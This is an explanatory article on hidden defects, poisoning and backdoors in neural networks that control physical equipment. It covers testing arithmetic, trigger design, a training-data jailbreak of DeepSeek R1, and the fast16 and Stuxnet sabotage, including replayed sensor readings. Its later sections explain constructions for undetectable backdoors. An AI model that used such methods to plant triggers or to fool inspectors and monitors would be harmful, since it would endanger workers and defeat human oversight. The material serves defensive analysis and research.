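# Hidden defects and sabotage in AI systems that cause physical damage

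## Hidden faults in AI systems and how they reach the physical world

A hidden defect is a fault, planted or accidental, that does not affect a system's behaviour under the conditions in which people test it. In systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), the fault can be in a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. Neural networks steer vehicles and robot arms, scan bridges and welds for cracks, and write some of the software that controls industrial equipment. A defect in one of these networks is a set of wrong numbers in a file, and it can cause the system to injure people or wreck machinery.

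In a hypothetical case, a factory installs a robot arm that lifts castings from a conveyor onto a lathe. A camera covers the floor around the arm, and ten times a second a neural network labels the image "person" or "empty". The arm stops when the label is "person". Before accepting the machine, the factory's engineers test the network on 100,000 camera images, with and without people, and it labels every one correctly. Four months later, a contractor walks in wearing a rain jacket with a broad diagonal stripe. The network labels the image "empty", and the arm keeps moving and breaks his shoulder. The training images may not have included a jacket like that, or someone may have deliberately arranged for the stripe to have this effect. The accident and the test record would look the same in both cases.

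### Data, weights and the limits of review

A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The weights determine what the network does. At the start of training they are arbitrary, and so is the output. A training program then feeds in an example with a known right answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with a very large number of examples. When a network is trained to label images "person" or "empty", nobody writes down what a person looks like. The weights come to reflect whatever regularities in the images help to separate the two, including ones the engineers never had in mind. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial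 Intelligence*, a Harvard policy report from 2019, pointed out that because a model learns only from its data, anyone who corrupts the data also corrupts the model.

If ordinary control software opens a relief valve when the pressure passes eight bar, an engineer can find the line that does this, check the figure against the design and ask who last changed it. A neural network has no such line to check, only numerical weights. One language model that a Microsoft researcher altered in 2026 has eight billion parameters (TechRadar, *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*). Reading each one for a second would take about 250 years and reveal very little, since a weight of 0.0173 means nothing apart from the weights around it. Security tools can flag an unauthorised change in program code, but poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model (Banerjee and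 Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*).

Weights can be inspected to some extent. In the Microsoft work, advanced AI agents could identify the altered weights when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required a comparison with the original file, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Such a comparison depends on provenance, a verifiable record of where a model and its data came from and whether they have changed since. It cannot reveal a fault that entered during the original training, because the original file contains the same fault.

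### From model to damage

A deployed network is one software component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and other parts, as Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, stress. In the factory, the path to the injury runs like this:

1. The sensor, a camera, turns the scene into numbers.
2. The model turns those numbers into a label, usually with a score for how strongly the image matches it.
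3. Control software compares the score with a threshold and makes the decision, stop or continue.
4. The actuator, a motor in the arm, carries out the command.
5. The physical process follows: a heavy arm is in motion, and a correct label half a second later comes too late.

The controllers and computers that run such machinery are called operational technology. In the example, the camera is sharp, the control software applies its rule correctly and the motor turns as commanded, so a technician who checks those parts after the accident finds nothing wrong. Safeguards at later steps can also stop the error. A pressure mat that cuts the power when someone steps on it would have prevented the contractor's shoulder injury, whatever the network's output.

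The Belfer Center describes a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car mistakes a stop sign for another sign and drives into other vehicles or pedestrians. In a robot that takes spoken instructions, the model outputs a plan rather than a label. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports a Binghamton University experiment in which a tampered language model changed one step of a kitchen task, and a physical robot used a plastic knife on a plastic hand instead of an apple.

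A network can also cause damage without controlling a machine. It might miss one kind of crack in ultrasound scans of a pressure vessel, or help an engineer calculate the load that a beam will bear and give an answer that is 15 per cent too high. People then trust the result and build or run something unsafe. The failure may come years later and far from the computer, and investigators will suspect bad steel or bad workmanship first. The sabotage program fast16, which involved no AI, also worked indirectly, by corrupting engineering calculations.

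A person who reads the output can catch an absurd result but may well miss a plausible error. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* relays a CNN report of a near miss in the spring of 2026, when a false, AI-assisted intelligence report almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the model, so the case is evidence only for the last part of the indirect path, where people come close to acting on a wrong output.

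### Points of entry

A fault can get into a model at any stage between the collection of its data and its latest update. Developers gather training data from public sources that no single organisation can fully vet. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, treats this weakness as central. Many developers also download a base model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task, and a fault in the base model can survive the adaptation. The model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file, so an intruder or employee with write access can change them. Smith and Ingram add that a fault can enter during conversion, when engineers shrink a model to fit a small device. Researchers have built models whose unwanted behaviour appears only after that step. An attacker can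 also alter the weights in a server's memory while leaving the stored file intact. The security firm Eclypsium did this through the components that manage the data centre, in a demonstration that Scripps News describes, though certain protections had to be off. Finally, an update may replace the model after a machine has passed its acceptance test, and an insecure update process lets an outsider choose the replacement.

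### Accident, sabotage and backdoor

If the contractor's jacket simply resembled nothing in the training images, the factory has an accidental defect. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that arise in training without anyone intending them. A network whose training pictures show cows only on grass may learn to use grass to identify cows, and an outsider who discovers this shortcut can exploit it just like a weakness planted on purpose. Sabotage is deliberate tampering meant to damage, degrade or mislead, rather than to steal information. One means of sabotage is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. If somebody doctored the factory's training images so that a diagonal stripe would change the network's output from "person" to "empty", the stripe is a trigger. Sabotage can also work without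 a trigger, since a tamperer could make the network slightly worse on every image and wait for an error to cause damage.

Accidental and planted defects differ in intent, which cannot be read from a model's weights. Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that malicious changes and innocent failures can both produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues encountered false alarms throughout their programme, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category of input may have been tampered with or may just be badly trained. Errors can also come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to fool an untampered network. In the Belfer Center's best-known illustration, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign exploit a weakness the network already had, without any backdoor.

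Banerjee and Aarne use AI integrity to mean that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications to its data, its weights or the infrastructure around them. They divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, and model subversion, which embeds behaviour that serves the attacker. Subversion covers steady political bias, backdoors, and "secret loyalties", where a model would work for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judge that current models are not yet capable of secret loyalties. One of their examples of subversion, a drone with a backdoor that makes it malfunction when a certain marker comes into view, would ordinarily be called sabotage.

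They consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect because benchmarks and performance monitoring reveal the loss of ability. That is reasonable for the large general-purpose models they write about, which developers measure constantly, but less convincing for a network that inspects welds. If the network begins to miss two more cracks in every thousand, monitoring may not reveal the change, because nobody separately counts the cracks it missed.

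A fault is undetectable if no efficient test can find it under stated assumptions. Showing this requires a mathematical proof, which researchers have supplied for certain specially constructed backdoors. Most faults that escape a test are merely undetected, and more time or better tools may still reveal them.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of the inputs that a machine meets in service, and testers draw *n* inputs at random from the same population. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is

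1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a fault that affects one input in a million, the factory's 100,000 test images give a chance of about 9.5 per cent. Nine times out of ten, the machine passes. Yet at ten images a second the camera takes a million images in about 28 hours, so a fault that the test would probably miss would occur, on average, about once in every 28 hours of operation. (Successive images resemble one another, so in practice the errors would come in clusters with longer gaps between them.)

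The same formula gives a bound when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of passing all *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for a small *p* gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The factory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its network fails on no more than about 3 images in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The bound applies only to the exact weights tested, so strictly the engineers must start counting again after an update.

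These figures are useful against accidents if the test inputs are a fair sample of what the machine will meet. Often they aren't, because of an oversight. For example, if the engineers collected all their images during a dry August, the images probably include nobody in a rain jacket.

An adversary can deliberately defeat this kind of testing. Whoever plants a backdoor also chooses its trigger, and can choose one that the test inputs never contain. The probability *p* that a test input reveals the fault is then zero, and so is the probability of finding it in *n* tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, whether the factory runs a hundred thousand tests or a hundred billion. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate still holds for ordinary inputs, but it does not limit the risk from an attacker, who can present the trigger once, at a time of his choosing. Acceptance tests measure clean performance, which is how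 well a model does its normal task when no trigger is present. The same model's attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour occurs, may be close to 100 per cent. A tester who does not know the trigger has no direct way to measure that rate.

Testers generally cannot find a trigger by brute force. A patch of 16 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ forms, more than a computer could try in the lifetime of the universe at a billion a second. That figure overstates the difficulty somewhat, since a backdoor may also respond to patterns that only resemble its trigger. But the tester doesn't know where in the image to look, or even whether the trigger is a visual pattern rather than, for example, a date. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes an example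 from the Microsoft research that activates when the clock passes into 2027. No test run in 2026 with a correct clock will include that condition. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that require two conditions together, one of which is absent from the developer's own test environment.

All of this applies to black-box inspection, which examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. White-box inspection, which has full access to the weights and structure, does not depend on a test that happens to include the trigger, but the weights are hard to interpret.

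### The public record

News searches on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed field case in which a backdoored AI model caused physical damage. Specialists gave similar accounts that year. Reese and colleagues wrote in January that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", and that they had tried their programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. In November, Help Net Security reported that Microsoft had not observed attackers using its technique. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that talk of "sleeper agents" went further than the evidence.

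Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, hold that integrity attacks are already happening outside the laboratory. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The text later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and allowed users to get past the model's safety restrictions. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an attack. This case is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because one person working alone planted behaviour in a widely used model through its training data, but there is no report of physical damage.

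Other real events have involved parts of the path from a hidden fault to physical damage. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though little information about the allegation is public. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The danger came from conventional malware that ran when a user loaded the files, not from what the networks had learned.

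It is hard to say how reassuring the absence of a known case should be. Reese and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, and their own detectors work less well on large, complex models, so a clean scan of a public repository is limited evidence. Sabotage could also go unrecognized. In the invented factory, an investigator would need the exact weights that were running on the day, and probably the training images as well, before even considering sabotage, and most people would accept an inquiry that ended with "unusual clothing, insufficient training data". Some cases may therefore have been recorded under another cause. This possibility is a reason to preserve weights and training records after an accident, but it is not evidence that any such case exists.

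## Fast16 and Stuxnet: sabotage that looked like ordinary failure

Fast16 and Stuxnet are malicious programs from the 2000s. Neither attacked an AI system, but both are documented cases of people secretly tampering with a computation to cause physical damage, which has no confirmed example yet among neural networks. Fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations so that designers would work from wrong figures. Stuxnet took over controllers at a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and put extra stress on the machines while the control room displays looked normal. The evidence about fast16 consists of the program and laboratory tests of it. Stuxnet was a real attack on a working plant, although the extent of the damage is uncertain.

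### How fast16 falsified a simulation

Engineers use the program LS-DYNA to simulate how structures behave in car crashes, explosions and other violent events. Somebody wrote the fast16 malware to make LS-DYNA give wrong answers, and timestamps in its files indicate that they were compiled between June and August 2005. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis of the malware, *fast16*, in April 2026.

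The central part of fast16 is a driver, software that runs inside the operating system. It sat between the disk and the programs that Windows loaded from it, and compared the code of certain programs with a list of 101 patterns. When it found a match, it could substitute altered instructions in the computer's memory. The file on the disk did not change, so an engineer who moved the disk to a clean computer and compared its copy of LS-DYNA with the maker's original would have found no difference.

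SentinelLABS ran the patterns against a large collection of programs from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. Those files were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. In May 2026 the security company Symantec confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the tampering began only in full-scale simulations of blasts and detonations, and the conditions the code checked for point to nuclear weapons research. Other simulations run on the same copy of LS-DYNA, such as car crashes, would have been unaffected.

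Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent study of one of the tampering routines, reports that the routine monitored the simulation and altered nothing until the run had progressed far enough. It then calculated a false response and applied it to the rest of the run, regardless of the true physics. It left low values unchanged and reduced higher ones gradually, so the false curve had no sudden jump. Two of the three tampering methods that Symantec identified also took effect gradually.

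An engineer who distrusts a simulation program may test it on a small problem with a known answer. On a computer infected with fast16, that test would have given the correct result, because only full-scale runs triggered the sabotage. The attackers did not have to present the trigger themselves, as they would with a backdoor triggered by a specially striped jacket, because the victims supplied it whenever they did their most important work.

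### Rules for successive versions

The 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Symantec infers that the attackers followed the target's software updates for years. To do so, they would have had to learn which version the target had installed, obtain a copy and find the right places in its code. The size of the alteration also differs between versions, and Symantec suggests that the attackers adapted it to what the designers were simulating at the time. The driver that contains all the groups has a timestamp of July 2005. If that is genuine, much of the work was finished by then.

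The number of groups alone could also mean that the attacker did not know which version the target used and prepared for every likely one. The differences in the tampering make Symantec's reading more probable but do not prove it.

### When the second machine agrees

Engineers who doubt an important result can repeat the calculation on another computer. Suppose each computer gives a wrong result in one run out of a thousand, perhaps because of a failing memory chip. These probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, both computers will be wrong in about one run out of a million, and they will hardly ever be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the answer is right.

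Fast16 removed the independence. It copied itself over the local network to other Windows computers and could install the same driver on each. SentinelLABS concludes that the attackers wanted equivalent errors across an entire facility. If every computer on a site is infected, the second wrong answer follows almost with certainty from the first. The effect on the evidence can be written as a ratio:

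P(agreement | clean site) / P(agreement | infected site) ≈ 1

Two computers give matching results whether both are clean or both are infected, so an engineer can't tell from a match whether the site is infected. Checking ten more computers on the same network would not help.

The way fast16 spread also helped to conceal it. Many worms of the period spread quickly and attracted attention, but fast16 stayed on the local network, where outside security companies had little chance of finding a copy. It also normally did not install itself on a computer where it found any of 18 security products. This created a risk for the attackers, because an uninfected computer could have produced results that contradicted those from the infected ones.

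According to SentinelLABS, a calculation on a separate system would have foiled the operation. That system would have to be off the site's network and set up from clean copies. Switching from LS-DYNA to AUTODYN might not have been enough, because fast16 had rules for both. However, Symantec found that the alterations varied between versions, which implies that two infected computers with different builds could have produced different results.

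### Whether anybody noticed

SentinelLABS describes fast16 as covert until 2026, which is accurate as far as security companies are concerned. In 2016 somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Almost ten years later, only one of those products classified the main file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

The people who ran the simulations may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec thinks the altered figures could have seemed reasonable to a layman but that an expert might have seen inconsistencies. Fast16 changed individual output values that physical laws tie to others in the same simulation, so the numbers might no longer have matched. Symantec's analysis of the code also found that, at full strength, the tampering cut some values to a small fraction of what they should have been. This contradicts Antiy CERT's earlier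 *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a Chinese security company's response to SentinelOne, which describes deviations that often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit.

The order of the rule groups may offer another clue. If the groups appear in the order the attackers added them, they added one for an older version of the software after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users noticed an anomaly and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. The company calls this evidence anecdotal, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as a second team at the site that had never updated. If Symantec is right, the users mistook the sabotage for a bug in the new release, which was reasonable because new releases often have bugs.

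The effect on the target is unknown. The false results could have made a failed design look successful, made a sound one look like a failure, or made no sense. Symantec expects that any of these would have delayed the work, but it inferred this from the code. Reversemode judged that the operation "likely" succeeded, but had no stronger evidence. SentinelLABS found fast16 by searching old collections of malware samples, and none of these analyses includes evidence from a victim's computer.

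### The evidence on who built it

The main clue to who wrote fast16 is a leak from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published material from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It included a list of driver names, with instructions for NSA operators who found another party's software on a computer they had broken into. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the NSA knew the name and wanted its staff to leave the driver alone, which fits either an American program or an ally's.

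The other evidence is weaker. SentinelLABS found markings from an old system for tracking source code versions, which suggest programmers trained in the kind of computing environment that governments and militaries often used. It also notes public reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in work relevant to nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that helped Symantec with its analysis, considered Iran a credible target in an assessment that Homeland Security Newswire carried as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

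The technical analyses of Fast16 provide evidence of when it was built and what kind of target it was meant for, but they do not document an attack at a particular place and time. Some other accounts go further. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes the program as "probably US in origin" and says it was deployed against Iran. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* dates an attack to 2005.

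Antiy CERT fully accepts the American origin. It criticizes SentinelOne for hinting at this attribution without stating it. It also accuses the company of deliberately timing its publication as psychological warfare, when tension between the United States and Iran was high. Antiy offers little direct evidence for this motive beyond the timing and SentinelOne's links to the US government, and the two companies have a history of public disputes.

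Antiy has a stronger case when it disputes the claim that fast16 preceded Stuxnet by five years. That figure runs from 2005 to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, but the attackers had been using Stuxnet well before then. Symantec puts the gap at about two years. Antiy also concludes that fast16 threatened buildings and water systems, because SentinelLABS had listed a Chinese structural design package and a Portuguese water modelling program as possible targets. Symantec has confirmed neither, though it says some of the patterns may belong to other simulation programs.

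### The recorded readings at Natanz

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial controller security, spent three years analysing Stuxnet. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines the results with what he could learn about the plant at Natanz, which enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, tall rotors that spin at very high speed. The centrifuge design was obsolete, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Iran tolerated constant breakages because it could make centrifuges faster than they crashed. When one began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it, and the rest of its group of 164 kept running. On the monitoring screens, a working centrifuge appeared as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot. Official press photographs from 2008 show some grey dots, and Langner thinks operators regarded them as normal.

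Sabotage is hard to notice in a plant like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses eight centrifuges in an average week and that an attacker causes two more to fail each week. If the breakages are independent, the weekly count ordinarily varies by about three in either direction (roughly the square root of eight), so a week with ten losses is unremarkable. The excess begins to stand out only after about eight weeks, when the plant would expect 64 losses, give or take 8, and would have recorded about 80.

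The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. It infected the Siemens controllers that operated the valves and placed its own code between their normal program and the signals from the plant. Most of the time this code passed the signals through unchanged. When a very specific combination of process conditions occurred, the code recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The controllers' normal program kept running, but it received false readings and its commands had no effect. The control room screens and any automatic alarms received the same recording.

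Meanwhile the attack code closed valves so that gas entered some centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose. Other valves should have opened to release the pressure. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers prevented this by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal.

The code also monitored the condition of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before a catastrophe. High enough pressure could have made hundreds of centrifuges fail at once, and Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers more likely wanted to weaken the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. If a rotor broke a week later, all the instruments would have been giving true readings at the time.

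### The change to rotor speed

In 2009 the attackers turned to a simpler method. About once a month, Stuxnet took over the controllers that set the speed of the rotors. In one attack it ran the rotors about a third faster than normal for fifteen minutes. In the next, it spent fifty minutes slowing them almost to a stop and bringing them back up. These rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and each pass can break them.

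Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the pressure attack, as Langner points out, though almost every published account says it did so during the speed attack too. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so nothing updated the figures in the controller's memory. A monitoring screen takes its figures from that memory, so it would have continued to show the speed from before the attack. The frozen figure looked right because the rotors normally turn at a constant speed.

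It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz could see rotor speeds on a screen. Langner points out that the staff could have heard the attack, because the sound changes noticeably when 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again. They would have had to take off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall.

### Duration, losses and discovery

The campaign lasted roughly two to three years. Someone submitted a copy of the first version to VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood then what it was. Antiy CERT, relying on press investigations, dates the first known attack to 2008. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the servers the attackers had used to monitor and modify the operation. Copies already on the controllers could keep running on their own, and the attackers had no technical way to stop them.

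Estimates of the losses depend on indirect evidence. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security inferred from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet a plausible cause. Langner is more cautious, because nobody has published the number of controllers Stuxnet infected and the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had a different cause. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it had enough spares to replace a thousand.

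Langner nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years. He thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage low so that the centrifuges would wear out sooner and the engineers would lose confidence in their plant. The restraint built into the pressure attack supports this. But an attack that worked badly would also have caused only modest losses, and Langner acknowledges that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing.

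In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, came across the later version of Stuxnet; broken centrifuges did not lead to the discovery. This version could spread by itself between computers on trusted networks and on USB sticks. It used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, which made it more conspicuous to antivirus researchers than its predecessor. Langner thinks that contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to other clients. It eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world.

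Langner's team then ran Stuxnet in a laboratory. An infected monitoring computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that was not part of their normal program, and a specialist could not have missed these queries. On 16 September 2010, by Langner's account, the team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. The pressure attack came to light only because the attackers had left its disabled code in the later version. Langner believes the 2007 version might have remained unknown without this oversight.

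### What each program defeated

Engineers can catch a fault in one computer by repeating the calculation on another, but Fast16 could defeat this check by putting the same fault into every computer on the site. Operators watch instruments to catch a process that leaves its safe limits. Stuxnet defeated this check during the pressure attack because the readings passed through controllers that the attackers had taken over. A more attentive operator or a second screen would not have helped, because the controllers were replaying the same 21 seconds of recorded readings.

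Both checks relied on equipment that the attackers had also reached. A computer that had never joined the site's network could have exposed fast16, and a pressure gauge with no connection to the controllers could have shown the rise in pressure at Natanz. Independent devices are a safeguard only while attackers can't reach them, and later attackers have also targeted plants' separate safety systems.

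## The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Security researchers eventually found fast16 and Stuxnet, but a dishonest trainer can give a neural network a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof concerns idealised models. Other researchers have followed it up with small software experiments, but none of this work involves physical equipment or a real attack.

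In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It sells this service to applicants. Whoever trained the factory's person detector could similarly make the network label a camera image of a worker "empty" by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice.

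### What an inspector would have to do

Suppose an inspector receives one model and must decide whether an honest or a dishonest trainer produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no inspector with a feasible amount of computing can do noticeably better than random guessing, which is right half the time. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability.

Training involves random choices, so the same procedure produces a different model on each run, and the formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h′* a model from the backdoored version. A test *A* outputs 1 when it classifies a model as suspicious. The two sorts of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test satisfies

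|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*)

Here *n* is the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key in bits. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The term negl(*n*) stands for a negligible quantity, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*, as 2⁻ⁿ does but 1/*n*¹⁰ does not. If honest and backdoored models are equally common, the inspector's success rate is at most 1/2 + negl(*n*)/2.

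The backdoored model must therefore perform almost exactly as well on clean inputs as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test and any real difference in accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

The definition has a weaker and a stronger version. Under the weaker one, black-box undetectability, no efficient inspection that only queries the model can detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability requires this to hold even if the inspector also has the weights and the training data.

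### A trigger that requires a signature

Software companies use digital signatures to show that an update comes from them. The signer uses a private key to turn a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on both. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether a signature is valid for a message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

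Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to a model. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker has encoded in the message. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary answer. In a camera image, the signature could be hidden in very slight differences in shade between pixels. The method works for any model because the check runs alongside the original network. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also requires this assumption.

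A tester without the private key could try to guess a valid signature at random. Suppose this is as hard as guessing a 128-bit secret, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values, as many as the patch of 16 grey pixels. A billion computers that each tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. In the formula for random testing, *p* is now 2⁻¹²⁸, so 10¹⁸ tests would find the backdoor with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

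A tester looking for a trigger patch may find one that is close enough to work. If the trigger is a signature, a single wrong bit makes the check fail and the model behaves as usual, so the tester never learns that he was close. Cleverer methods than guessing fail too, because an efficient way to find a triggering input would also be an efficient way to forge signatures.

This result covers only black-box inspection. An engineer who studies the weights may recognise the signature check, since the construction does not hide it. She still could not produce an input that triggers it, because the model contains only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version whose check takes up just four layers and would look more natural inside a large network, but they could not prove that it escapes white-box inspection.

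Further training will not necessarily remove the check. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would affect the output, and when an input has no valid signature, the weights in the check generally don't affect the output. The paper also proves a more general result, that a trainer can combine three copies of any network with a majority vote so that changing one weight never changes the output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then leaves every weight unchanged. A buyer would probably notice a network that could not learn anything new, so in practice a check that survives while the rest of the network learns is the greater danger.

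### Why an observer cannot copy the trigger

If a stripe on a jacket triggers a backdoor, anyone who sees it work can put the same stripe on another jacket. A backdoor triggered by a digital signature can't be copied this way, because a signature is valid only for the message it signs. If an observer copies the signature bits from one image into another, the signature is invalid and the model labels the image as usual. A secure signature scheme also resists forgery by someone who has collected thousands of signed images.

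Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two people trying to make a new triggering input. One has only the model, while the other can also submit inputs of her choice and receive the triggered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra information improves her chance of success by at most a negligible amount. Reusing a triggered input she has already received does not count as success. The definition has to be comparative because many models have adversarial examples that people can find without any key.

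The signature must reach the model intact, but a pattern captured by a camera picks up noise, and one wrong bit invalidates the signature. To use this backdoor in the factory, an attacker would probably have to alter the data between the camera and the network. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can repair damaged bits, would make the trigger less fragile.

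### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their white-box result concerns a learning method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The model has one hidden layer of neurons. A program draws the weights of this layer at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and never adjusts them. Each neuron combines the input with its random weights and passes the sum through a cosine, which gives a number between −1 and 1, called a feature. Training only determines how much each feature counts towards the answer. For an input *x*, feature number *i* is

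φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

where *gᵢ* is the neuron's list of random weights, *gᵢ* · *x* is the sum of the products of those weights with the input values, and *bᵢ* is a random offset. The model multiplies each feature by its trained weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative.

A dishonest trainer changes only the way the program draws the *gᵢ*. He chooses a secret list of numbers, the key *k*, and arranges for every *gᵢ* · *k* to lie very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, he adds *k* to the input. The angle inside each cosine then grows by some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns make no difference to a cosine, and half a turn reverses its sign:

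φᵢ(*x* + *k*) ≈ −φᵢ(*x*)

Suppose a model has three features with values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and training gave them weights of 2, 1 and −1 (the numbers are invented). The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is positive and means "person". Adding the key changes the features to roughly −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5. The total is now about −0.8, so the label changes to "empty". This works whatever weights training produces, as long as the total for an ordinary input is not too close to zero.

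The training data and the training are therefore both genuine. An auditor who repeated the last step with the same features would get the same model. The only evidence of tampering is in the *gᵢ*, which look random, as they would without tampering.

If an inspector plotted each *gᵢ* as a point in space, untampered weights would form a round cloud. Tampered weights would form thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". In two dimensions, the layers would be visible as stripes. In hundreds of dimensions, they blur into an ordinary bell curve from almost every angle, and the inspector does not know which angle would reveal them.

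Telling such layers from a true normal distribution is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang showed that an efficient solution would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is estimating the shortest distance between two points of a lattice. The backdoor proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. Post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on the same family of problems.

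Suppose somebody had an efficient test for backdoored models. Given a set of points of unknown origin, they could use the points as first-layer weights, train the rest of the model honestly and apply the test. The result would show whether the points lay in layers, which cryptographers think nobody can determine efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network with random weights. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

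The random-features backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the signature version. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so an observer who obtains an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then add it to any other input.

### Certificates of robustness

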